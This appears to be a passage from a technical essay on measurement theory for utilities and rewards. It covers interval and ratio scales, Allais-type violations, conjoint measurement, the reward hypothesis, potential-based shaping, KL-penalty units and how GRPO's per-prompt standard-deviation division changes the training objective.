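Here the probabilities are used to measure the values of the outcomes. Probability is an absolute scale, so 0.7 means the same for every gamble, and the traveller's answer applies that number to the outcomes. Narens and Luce therefore count this as a form of derived measurement. Later theories, most notably the statistician Leonard Savage's, obtain the probabilities as well as the values from preferences.

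It takes more than one answer to refute an interval scale. Suppose there is also a bus that arrives tomorrow night (D), and the traveller finds it exactly as good as an even chance of the train or the two-day wait. Its utility must then be half the train's 0.7, or 0.35, so the traveller should find the bus as good as a 0.35 chance of the flight, with the wait otherwise. If the traveller instead says 0.5, and still gives an answer near 0.5 when the assistant repeats the question, no utility function fits all three answers.

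The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer 1 million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u(1 million) to be greater than 0.89u(1 million) + 0.10u(5 million), so 0.11u(1 million) must be greater than 0.10u(5 million). The second preference requires the reverse.

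The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that permits this pattern, risk-weighted expected utility, and in *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) she answers critics of how it does so. The theory gives the chance p of doing better than the worst outcome the weight r(p) instead of p. Suppose r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The theory then ranks both of the common choices higher, since the certain million has value 1, against about 0.99 for its alternative, and the 10 per cent chance of 5 million has value 0.02, against about 0.012 for its alternative.

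The adjustment also changes the utilities implied by the traveller's answer. If this traveller squares probabilities, a 0.7 chance counts as 0.49, so the train has utility 0.49 and the ratio of the steps is 51/49 instead of 3/7. The question about the bus wouldn't reveal the squaring, because 0.5² × 0.7² equals 0.35². The figure 3/7 holds for any choice of unit and zero, but only if the traveller's choices satisfy the independence axiom, which some reasonable people's choices violate.

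### Judged strength of preference

Instead of offering gambles, the assistant could ask whether going from the two-day wait to the train is a larger improvement than going from the train to the flight. Enough answers of this kind also yield an interval scale, but only if they meet certain conditions. One is that if the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from a′ to b′, and the step from b to c is at least as large as the step from b′ to c′, then the step from a to c must be at least as large as the step from a′ to c′. Caldini (2022), in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*, proves a theorem for utilities that represent both the order of the options and comparisons of their differences, without gambles.

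Many economists distrust such judgments because they seem to rest on introspection, while choices can be observed. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) find a middle position in the work of Patrick Suppes, who treated utility as representing differences in preference but still linked it to choices. Payments are one possible link, as when a user pays more for one improvement in a chatbot's response than for another.

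Scales from gambles and from judged strength rank the outcomes in the same order, but their steps may differ in size. Suppose the traveller judges the step up to the train to be almost as large as the step from the train to the flight, so that the three outcomes score 0, 0.49 and 1 on the strength scale, v. The gambles gave 0, 0.7 and 1, which are the square roots of those strengths. The difference may arise because the traveller dislikes risk, which raises the utility of the certain train in the gamble questions without making the train more desirable as an outcome.

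A system that maximised the expected value of v would make the wrong choice for this traveller. A standby ticket with a 0.6 chance of the flight has an expected v of 0.6, above the train's 0.49, so the system would buy the ticket. But the traveller prefers the train to any ticket with less than a 0.7 chance. If the axioms hold, the scale from gambles is the right one for acting on one person's behalf under risk. That doesn't establish that the scale measures how much an outcome benefits the person, so using it in a formula that adds benefits across people would require a further argument.

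### Joining things and finding a zero

Neither gambles nor judged differences provide a zero. Nebel's contrast between mixing and joining, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, illustrates why. Mixing an outcome with itself, in any proportions, gives the same outcome, whereas joining a rod to an exact copy doubles the length.

Measurement by joining is called extensive measurement, and the pan balance for mass is a case of it. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, examines whether well-being could have the same structure. Write a ∘ b for the result of joining a and b. Besides a complete and transitive order, the theory has three axioms:

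- Grouping makes no difference: a ∘ (b ∘ c) is equal in rank to (a ∘ b) ∘ c.
- Independence: a is at least as good as b exactly when a ∘ c is at least as good as b ∘ c, and likewise with c in front.
- The Archimedean axiom: if a is better than b, then enough copies of a joined to c are at least as good as the same number of copies of b joined to d, however bad c is and however good d is.

These conditions hold exactly when there is a function f that respects the order and satisfies f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b). Only the unit of f is arbitrary. Its zero is fixed, because adding a constant k to every value would make the left side f(a ∘ b) + k and the right side f(a) + f(b) + 2k, which are equal only if k is 0. Anything that changes nothing when joined to something else has the value 0.

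Psychologists and philosophers have applied this test to episodes of pleasure and pain, where joining two episodes means having one straight after the other. An hour in a waiting room has value zero if adding it to any other episode makes that episode neither better nor worse. If people prefer an afternoon at the beach to the same afternoon followed by an hour in the waiting room, the hour has negative value, even if a designer assumed that an hour in which nothing happens must be zero.

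Independence is harder to defend when the idea is extended to whole lives. Many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain equally good parts in a different order. Nebel's example is someone who works for years to become an astronaut and then succeeds. If those years had been spent just as pleasantly on something else, the later success might be worth less. If such judgments are correct, the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its parts.

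The Archimedean axiom implies that for any long and wonderful life, some number of barely worthwhile hours joined together would make a better one. Many people reject this. But dropping the axiom while keeping Independence has an equally odd consequence. If no number of barely worthwhile hours matches a wonderful life made up of equally good seconds, then no number matches even one of those seconds. This is because if a million such hours were at least as good as one second, then by Independence a million of them for every second would be at least as good as the whole life.

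One can also join whole lives as members of one population. Someone who cares about equality will then reject Independence for the goodness of populations, because adding the same third group to two populations can create inequality in one of them and reverse their ranking. Nebel concludes that every available way of joining commits its user to a controversial claim about the good, and leaves open whether a sum of well-being exists. The operation must also be natural, because given any unbounded scale and enough objects, one could define "a joined to b" as some object whose number is the sum of a's and b's numbers, and the axioms would hold by construction.

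A shortcut is to declare some level on an interval scale to be zero. Philosophers and economists have proposed the value of never existing, the value of a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse, the value that lives approach as they become very short, and the value of the worst life among the available options. These levels can differ. For example, one may hold that a life is better for the person than never existing but that adding it doesn't improve the world. Nebel objects that declaring a level to be zero doesn't make it zero well-being, just as assigning 0 to the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale doesn't make it zero temperature.

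Declared zeros are still useful for claims about change. If the traveller already holds a ticket for the bus, valued at 0.35, the flight is an improvement of 0.65 and the train an improvement of 0.35, a ratio of about 1.86. If the traveller has no ticket and faces the two-day wait, the flight is an improvement of 1 and the train an improvement of 0.7, a ratio of about 1.43. When a reward measures improvement on the status quo, its definition must therefore specify the status quo.

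### Trade-offs between attributes

Many things that people value can't be joined, and many people find questions about gambles unnatural. Conjoint measurement, developed in the 1960s, works from a single ranking of options that differ in two or more attributes. Narens and Luce describe it as perhaps the clearest proof that measurement from first principles doesn't require joining. Their examples include loudness, which depends on a sound's intensity and frequency.

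Suppose a client orders translations that differ in waiting time and in errors per chapter, and finds these pairs equally good:

- 20 errors after 1 hour, and 12 errors after 2 hours;
- 12 errors after 1 hour, and 6 errors after 2 hours;
- 20 errors after 2 hours, and 12 errors after 3.5 hours.

By the first two ties, cutting errors from 20 to 12 makes up for the second hour of waiting, and so does cutting them from 12 to 6. If the attributes contribute separately, those two improvements have equal value, although one removes eight errors and the other six. We set that value at 1. By the third tie, lengthening the wait from 2 hours to 3.5 also lowers the total by 1. With 20 errors after 1 hour set at 0, the totals are as follows.

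| | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 12 errors | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 errors | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table predicts that the client will find 6 errors after 3.5 hours exactly as good as 12 errors after 2 hours, since both total 0. The client hasn't yet compared the two. If the client clearly prefers one, no separate values for errors and waiting can be added to reproduce the ranking. Theorists call the general form of this condition double cancellation. A simpler condition is that the ranking of two error counts must not depend on the wait. A client who prefers fewer errors in a slow translation but more errors in a fast one would violate it.

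When the conditions hold, along with structural ones that guarantee enough options, each attribute has an interval scale, and the scales share a unit but have separate zeros. The client's trade-offs provide the exchange rate that the designer of the warehouse robot had to guess when setting five minutes per broken item. They don't provide a real zero for either attribute. They also don't show how the client feels about risk, so the totals need not match the utilities derived from the client's choices between gambles.

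### Barzilai on adding and multiplying utilities

Jonathan Barzilai, an industrial engineer, thinks the usual constructions don't permit the arithmetic people perform on their results. Barzilai (2006), in *On the Mathematical Modelling of Measurement*, compares a set of objects with only one operation, such as joining, to a calculator with only one button. A numerical model with both addition and multiplication has two buttons, so it can't represent those objects. For preference, where nobody has established an absolute zero, Barzilai proposes the same model as for dates. We can't add 3 May to 5 June or divide one by the other, but we can subtract them and compare the resulting periods. Mathematicians call this structure a one-dimensional affine space. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, builds on this model to combine preferences in engineering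 design and group decisions.

Barzilai concludes that addition and multiplication don't apply to the values on a utility scale. This is correct for plain sums of utilities. The traveller's train and bus have utilities 0.7 and 0.35, which add up to 1.05, more than the flight's 1. Subtracting 0.1 from every utility is an admissible change, and it makes the sum 0.85, less than the flight's 0.9. So whether the sum exceeds the flight's utility depends on the arbitrary choice of zero.

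Expectations also involve adding and multiplying, but their weights sum to one. If every utility u becomes au + b, the expected utility becomes

Σpᵢ(auᵢ + b) = aΣpᵢuᵢ + bΣpᵢ = aΣpᵢuᵢ + b.

Changing the unit or zero of the utility scale changes expected utility in the same way as each single utility, so a comparison between two gambles, or between a gamble and a certain outcome, never reverses. Barzilai's own model permits the calculation because it multiplies a difference by a pure number and never multiplies two utilities together. For example, the expected utility of the traveller's standby ticket is u(C) + 0.7(u(A) − u(C)), which starts at u(C) and moves 0.7 of the way to u(A).

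Weighted averaging also has a physical counterpart. Narens and Luce point out that mixing two gases of different temperatures in fixed proportions produces a weighted mean of the temperatures. Equal amounts of the same gas at 20 and 40 degrees Celsius settle at 30, and calculating the mean in Fahrenheit gives the same final temperature, although each scale has an arbitrary zero. Barzilai's objection holds against products and ratios of utilities on an interval scale, and against sums whose ranking depends on the zero, but not against expected utility.

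Plain sums on one interval scale rank options consistently when every option has the same number of terms, because moving the zero then changes every total equally. Nebel warns that even then the total need not be an amount of anything.

### Michell on whether value is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic doubt in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). He argues that measuring an attribute involves two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute has the structure of a quantity, with magnitudes composed of smaller magnitudes of the same kind. The instrumental task is to devise a procedure for estimating those magnitudes. The scientific task comes first because nothing guarantees that a given attribute is a quantity, but Michell says psychologists have mostly gone straight to the instrumental task. He found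 44 psychology textbooks in one university library, and 39 of them, broadly following Stevens, defined measurement as assigning numbers or the like to things by some rule. Under that definition, assigning numbers by any rule counts as measurement, even if the attribute is not a quantity.

The charge applies to a lot of work on value. A team that asks people to score a chatbot's answers from 1 to 7 and then trains on the averages has a procedure, but it may never have checked whether the steps between scores are equal or even comparable. The questions about the bus and the 6-error translation are small examples of such a check. Michell allows the evidence to be indirect. Nobody can lay two temperatures end to end, for example, and the evidence that temperature is a quantity came from theories that relate it to other things.

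Defenders of psychological testing reply that researchers do make this check. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, point to item response models, in which the probability that someone answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability and on features of the question, such as difficulty. Researchers routinely test such models against data, and at least one class of them has the form of additive conjoint measurement, allowing for error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that researchers can test the assumption that ability is a quantity only together with the rest of the model. Michell (2004) answers that mainstream researchers, including those who use these models, still neglect to test the hypothesis of quantity.

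A quantitative model of a client's answers should clearly allow for error, since two inconsistent answers on a busy afternoon don't refute it. But a good fit is weak evidence that value is quantitative if a model that uses only the order of the answers would predict them equally well. The informative comparisons are those where the two models make different predictions, such as the untested tie in the translation table.

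Michell's standard for a quantity may be too strict. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who finds Michell's history largely convincing, suspects that position in space would fail it, because a position is a three-dimensional vector. Dates, like positions, don't have ratios, but the periods between them do. The same is true of a utility derived from gambles, so the evidence has to show only that differences in utility behave like magnitudes.

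Sometimes the evidence supports an order but no comparison of differences. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, recalls that Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale, denied that it measured intelligence and claimed only that it placed people in a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. In a heterogeneous order, the steps differ in kind. Reviewers of medical answers might use the grades "dangerous", "wrong but harmless", "correct but confusing" and "correct and clear". The first step up removes a danger, the next corrects the facts, and the last improves the prose. Reviewers could agree completely on the order but contradict themselves from one day to the next when comparing the sizes of the steps. In that case the evidence would support only an ordinal scale.

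## Adding rewards over time and across tasks

The warehouse robot's return adds up rewards over the minutes of a job, and a chatbot's training objective adds up rewards over thousands of prompts. All the rewards in a sum must be in the same unit. As with plain sums of utilities, the zero can be arbitrary only if every option has the same number of terms. The robot's zero can't be arbitrary, because some routes take more steps than others. When two chatbots answer the same list of prompts, the zero can be arbitrary because both sums have the same number of terms.

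### When preferences take the form of a return

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which preferences fit this description. They start with histories, which are finite sequences of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. The empty history has no steps.

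If preferences among gambles over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u. But that reward may depend on every earlier step, so computing it can require remembering the whole run. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom.

Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires the difference in utility between "t, then A" and "t, then B" to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Choices between gambles can test this. If γ(t) is 0.9, a person who satisfies the axiom is indifferent between these two:

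- a 10/19 chance of "t, then A", and otherwise B;
- a 10/19 chance of "t, then B", and otherwise A.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. Applying the equation step by step turns u into the discounted return. Bowling and colleagues also prove that r is unique up to a positive factor, so this reward is on a ratio scale. Its zero comes from the empty history. If h is empty, the equation becomes u(t) = r(t), so a step has a positive reward exactly when a run consisting of that step alone is better than no run at all.

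Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose the warehouse's owner wants the robot to photograph two shelves from different sides, in either order. At the second shelf, a photograph from the right must earn more than one from the left if the robot photographed the first shelf from the left, and less if it photographed the first from the right. No reward that depends only on the second step can do both. Bowling and colleagues trace problems of this form to the fifth axiom. The designer can solve this problem by adding the side of the first photograph to what the robot observes at the second shelf.

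A limit on an average is harder to repair. Suppose the robot should work as fast as possible while breaking no more than one item per job on average. A policy that takes 20 minutes and breaks one item is then better than one that takes 12 minutes and breaks two, because the faster policy exceeds the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with one that takes 30 minutes and breaks nothing gives averages of 25 minutes and 0.5 breakages for the slower policy, and 21 minutes and 1 breakage for the faster one. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with the faster policy is now better. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function represents the goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

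### Changes that keep the ranking of policies

A designer may want to rewrite a reward function, for instance to help the robot learn faster. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, but adding a bonus often does. If the designer adds 1 for every metre the robot moves towards the packing bench, the robot can collect the bonus indefinitely by backing away a metre and returning. If the designer also subtracts 1 for every metre the robot moves away, backing away and returning adds nothing to the total reward.

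With that correction, the bonus is a case of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), here minus the distance to the bench, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the first remaining term shrinks to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this kind of shaping in 1999. They also proved a converse, that a bonus without this form will make the wrong policy best in some environment.

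When runs can end, the potential must be zero in every final state, because no later step subtracts the last potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition. If the robot may finish either at the bench or at a charging dock 20 metres away, leaving the dock's potential at −20 would reduce the robot's total reward by 20 when it finishes there. The potential must also stay fixed during training for the classical guarantee to hold. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or other guidance as the system learns. These methods therefore need their own guarantees.

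In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) identify every change to a reward function that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given environment with a given discount. These changes are positive scaling, potential-based shaping, redistribution, and combinations of the three. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average. For example, if a fast grab breaks an item one time in ten, a reward of −5 for each breakage gives the same expected return as −0.5 for each fast grab.

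That equivalence depends on the environment. In a warehouse where fast grabs break an item three times in ten, the reward for breakages averages −1.5 per grab, while the flat penalty is still −0.5. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove that if the evidence fixes a reward only up to redistribution, the average reward for an action can take any value in a new environment where the action's results have different probabilities.

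Keeping the best policy best is a weaker requirement than keeping the whole ranking. In each state, the best actions must remain tied for best, but every other action may fall short of them by any amount. If three policies have returns of 10, 9 and 2, changing the returns to 10, 2 and 9 doesn't affect which is best. But training that stops before reaching the best policy could then produce the third policy instead of the second, which was originally much better. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order because practical algorithms often stop early.

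The table combines results from both papers. It leaves out changes to the rewards for steps that can never happen, which are always harmless.

| What must stay the same | Changes of reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The set of best policies | Any change that keeps the best actions best in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
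| The best policy when the objective also rewards randomness, with a fixed weight | Shaping and redistribution, but not scaling |
| The order of all pieces of runs, without gambles | Scaling always; in some environments, any increasing relabelling that keeps zero at zero |

The row on gambles over complete runs describes an interval scale. Shaping with a potential of k in every starting state subtracts k from every return, which moves the zero, and multiplying rewards by a positive constant changes the unit. Bowling and colleagues get a ratio scale because their preferences also cover histories that stop at any point, including the empty history.

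An order alone can determine little about the rewards, as the last row shows. Comparing a piece of a run with the same piece plus one more step shows whether that step's reward is positive or negative, so zero has to stay at zero. But without gambles, the sizes of the rewards may remain undetermined, and Skalse and colleagues note that such data are not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

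### When the zero matters

Suppose a two-step route earns a total reward of 5 and a ten-step route earns 3. If a programmer adds 1 to the reward for every step, the totals become 7 and 13. In general, adding c to every step adds 2c to the short route's total and 10c to the long one's, so the long route has the higher total whenever c is greater than 0.25.

A run that has ended earns nothing more, so a step with a reward of zero is as good as being finished. Adding 1 to every step makes each step better than being finished, which gives the robot a reason to put off finishing. To change the zero without changing the ranking, the programmer would also have to add 1 for each step after the end. If the short route is followed by eight steps of standing still at a reward of 1 each, it gets 15 against the long route's 13, which restores the original difference of 2.

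In an endless task with discounting, the same shift does not change the ranking of policies. Adding c to every step adds c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ), to every policy's return. With γ at 0.9, adding 1 per step raises all returns by 10. This is potential-based shaping with a potential Φ of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, since γΦ − Φ then equals c. The shift fails for routes that end because shaping requires a potential of zero in the final state, and this potential is not zero there.

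The zero can therefore be arbitrary for a sorting robot that never stops, but not for a delivery robot that does. The same issue arises with language models. A reward model's scores are on a difference scale, so their zero is arbitrary, which is harmless if each response gets a single score. But suppose a grader scores every step of a mathematical solution and the program adds the scores. A solution with four steps at 1 each gets 4, and a rambling one with twelve steps at 0.2 each gets 2.4. Adding 0.5 to every score is an admissible change, but it reverses the ranking, with totals of 6 and 8.4. Averaging the step scores would avoid the reversal, but a designer would still have to decide whether the average step is what matters.

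The discount also has a unit, because it applies per step and each step lasts a certain time. Suppose γ is 0.99 per minute, and the robot can earn either 10 after an hour or 1 after a minute. The discounted values are 5.47 and 0.99, so waiting is better. If the programmer switches to steps of one second and leaves γ at 0.99, the 10 is worth almost nothing and the 1 is worth 0.55, so the preference reverses. The correct discount per second is the sixtieth root of 0.99, or about 0.99983.

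### One scaling factor for all prompts

When a chatbot answers a fixed list of prompts, developers usually add up its expected rewards:

U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x)r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model π gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove how far the rewards can change without affecting the ranking of models. Two reward functions r and r′ rank all possible models in the same order if and only if

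r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a positive.

Each prompt may have its own shift b(x), but all prompts must share the factor a.

One direction is easy to prove. The probabilities of the responses to a prompt add up to 1, so b(x) adds the same amount to every model's total, and a scales every total by the same factor.

For the other direction, suppose that r and r′ give totals U and U′ that rank all models alike. Then U′ is an increasing function f of U. For any two models, consider a third whose response probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Its U is the same weighted average of their values of U, and likewise for U′. So f turns every weighted average of two values of U into the same weighted average of the corresponding values of U′. An increasing function with this property is a straight line, so U′ = aU + b with a > 0.

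The sum of π(y|x)[r′(x, y) − a·r(x, y)] therefore equals b for every model. If a model always gives the same response to one prompt and we replace that response with another, the sum stays at b, so r′ − a·r must be the same for both responses. This difference can therefore depend only on the prompt, and we call it b(x).

Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a medicine, with a reward of 10 for the right dose and 0 for a wrong one. Another asks for a birthday poem, with a reward of 3 for a charming poem and 1 for a dull one. A model that gives the right dose and a dull poem totals 11, and a model that gives the wrong dose and a charming poem totals 3. Adding 100 to both poem rewards makes the totals 111 and 103, and the difference remains 8. Multiplying the original poem rewards by 10 instead makes the totals 20 and 30, and the model that gets the dose wrong now ranks higher.

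The rewards on different prompts are thus interval scales with separate zeros and a common unit, like the client's scales for errors and waiting time in translations. Whitfill and Slocum note that the mathematics is the same as for decisions under uncertainty, with prompts in place of possible states of the world. If a developer's preferences among models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, some reward function represents them in this additive form. The developer still needs evidence about how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum collected such evidence by asking people what they would pay for each improvement.

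The separate zeros are harmless only because every model answers every prompt. Suppose instead that a customer-service agent chooses its own tasks, and in an hour can close either ten easy requests worth 1 each or three hard ones worth 4 each. The easy requests total 10 and the hard ones 12, so the agent should choose the hard ones. Adding 1 to the reward for every request changes the totals to 20 and 15, so the agent should now choose the easy ones. The zero matters here for the same reason as with the robot's routes.

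### The unit of the drift penalty

Chatbot developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when training moves the model away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. The objective becomes the average reward minus βD, where β is a weight and D measures the drift. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's responses. D depends only on probabilities, so it has no unit of reward. To subtract βD from a reward, β must be in units of reward. It is the amount of reward that makes up for one unit of drift.

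The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the better response 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying all rewards by 10 while leaving β at 1 raises that figure to 99.995 per cent, even though the responses are still ranked in the same order. Without a penalty, the best policy would have stayed the same. Adding a constant to all the rewards on one prompt still has no effect, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1.

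An objective that rewards randomness in a policy, instead of penalising drift, behaves the same way, which is why the table of invariances omits scaling from that objective's row. If a designer treats β as a number without units, only shifts of the reward are harmless, as on a difference scale. Scaling is also harmless when β is converted together with the reward. β must also be converted when the base of the logarithm changes. Measuring drift in base 2 instead of with natural logarithms multiplies D by 1.44, so β must be multiplied by 0.69.

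Whitfill and Slocum faced this problem when they compared training on payment data with training on ordinary comparisons. They rescaled the payments so that their standard deviation matched that of the scores implied by the comparisons, because otherwise the same β would have meant different things in the two runs. They also point out that a penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the model may move. A limit such as "at most 5 units of drift" isn't expressed in units of reward, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change its meaning.

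### Dividing by the standard deviation within each prompt

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024 as a training method for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and an automatic checker typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

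The advantage doesn't change if someone rescales all rewards or moves their zero, so it seems to pass the test for meaningfulness. But it also doesn't change if someone multiplies the rewards on a single prompt by 10, which is not an admissible change when the prompts share a unit. The rewards are 10 apart on the medicine prompt and 2 apart on the poem prompt, yet after the division, groups with the same mixture of good and bad answers have the same advantages on both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two answers per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward. Evidence about how much better one answer is, which may have been expensive to collect, then has no effect on them.

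Right-or-wrong rewards already share a unit, since every right answer counts 1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this shared unit because the standard deviation differs between prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, its reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the resulting objective.

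Without the division, each update moves the model, on average, in the direction that raises p, and the objective is the mean success rate. The division multiplies the update on each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO approximately maximises the mean of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts. By the same reasoning, Davis and Recht find that rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers, has an objective close to the mean of log p.

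All three objectives rise and fall together on a single prompt, but they can rank trade-offs between prompts differently. For example, an update might raise the success rate on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.60 and lower it on another from 0.98 to 0.90.

| Objective | First prompt | Second prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1.571 to 1.772 | 2.858 to 2.498 | 2.214 to 2.135 |
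| log p | −0.693 to −0.511 | −0.020 to −0.105 | −0.357 to −0.308 |

The update raises the mean success rate but lowers GRPO's objective. Compared with the plain mean, GRPO gives a small change in p about 7.1 times as much weight at 0.98, but only twice as much at 0.50. One could defend the extra weight with an argument about value, such as that going from 2 errors in 100 to 10 in 100 ruins a product's reputation for reliability. But statisticians use the arcsine to make the random error in an observed proportion roughly equal at all success rates, which is no evidence of how much the product's mistakes matter.

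Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to p itself, but they don't think the choice is very fundamental. If the model is flexible enough to succeed on every prompt, always answering correctly is optimal whichever one is used. They compare the choice between GRPO and plain training to the choice between two standard error measures for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task. They also admit that the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts.

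This reply addresses only the best policy, not how the others rank. It is right about a model that can reach a success rate of 1 on every prompt, but most training runs end well before that, and until then improving on one prompt can make the model worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a training run with a different method, which learns directly from comparisons, and 27 per cent of them ended with a higher loss than at the start. In such trade-offs, the shape of the objective affects which prompts improve and which get worse. Division by the standard deviation doesn't preserve the ranking of policies, unlike potential-based shaping, which also changes how a system learns.

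### Group size and variants of GRPO

The arcsine is exact only for very large groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the update for a group of any size. If k answers out of G are right, the update on that prompt equals σ times a direction that makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Here σ is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. Without dividing by σ, the update would be σ² times that direction. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

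Such groups are common at extreme success rates. At a success rate of 0.98, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain only right answers. The prompt therefore gets an extra weight of about 2.6 instead of the 7.1 that the arcsine implies.

Engineers usually choose the group size by convention or to limit computation, but it can also determine whether the update in the table counts as an improvement. With two or three answers per group, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only rescales the updates, and the objective is the mean success rate. With four, Bay and Yearick's formula gives a gain of 0.162 on the first prompt and a loss of 0.136 on the second, so the objective still rises. With eight, the gain is 0.186 and the loss is 0.196, so the objective falls.

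The small constant ε that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero has a similar effect. Davis and Recht show that a larger ε brings the objective closer to the mean success rate. Since ε is added to a standard deviation of rewards, it has the same unit as the rewards. If someone records right answers as 100 instead of 1 and leaves ε unchanged, the influence of ε falls to a hundredth of what it was.

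The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that the objective is then the mean success rate for any group size G, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements. Designers who drop the division still have to choose how to weight the prompts, because a right answer counts equally on every prompt in the plain mean. A designer who thinks the medicine matters more than the poem has to add weights.

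To estimate how much the division matters in practice, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematical problems, each with a success rate measured over 64 attempts by one model. In the limit of large groups, problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9 per cent of the total update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the simulated prompts had reached a mean success rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it.

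The simulation shows that the division can speed up learning on hard prompts. But it couldn't have produced a trade-off like the one in the table, because it gave every prompt its own parameter, so progress on one prompt never hurt performance on another. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a real model with a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Dropping both the division and a normalisation for answer length gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. The runs ended after 80 steps, when every variant was still changing, so they are weak evidence of where the methods would end up.

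The division also makes the drift penalty's weight relative to the reward vary from prompt to prompt, even though the designer set a single β. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the division rescales the reward but not a penalty that the program subtracts separately. To offset one unit of drift, the success rate must therefore rise by about 0.5β on a prompt where p is 0.50, but by only 0.14β on one where p is 0.98.

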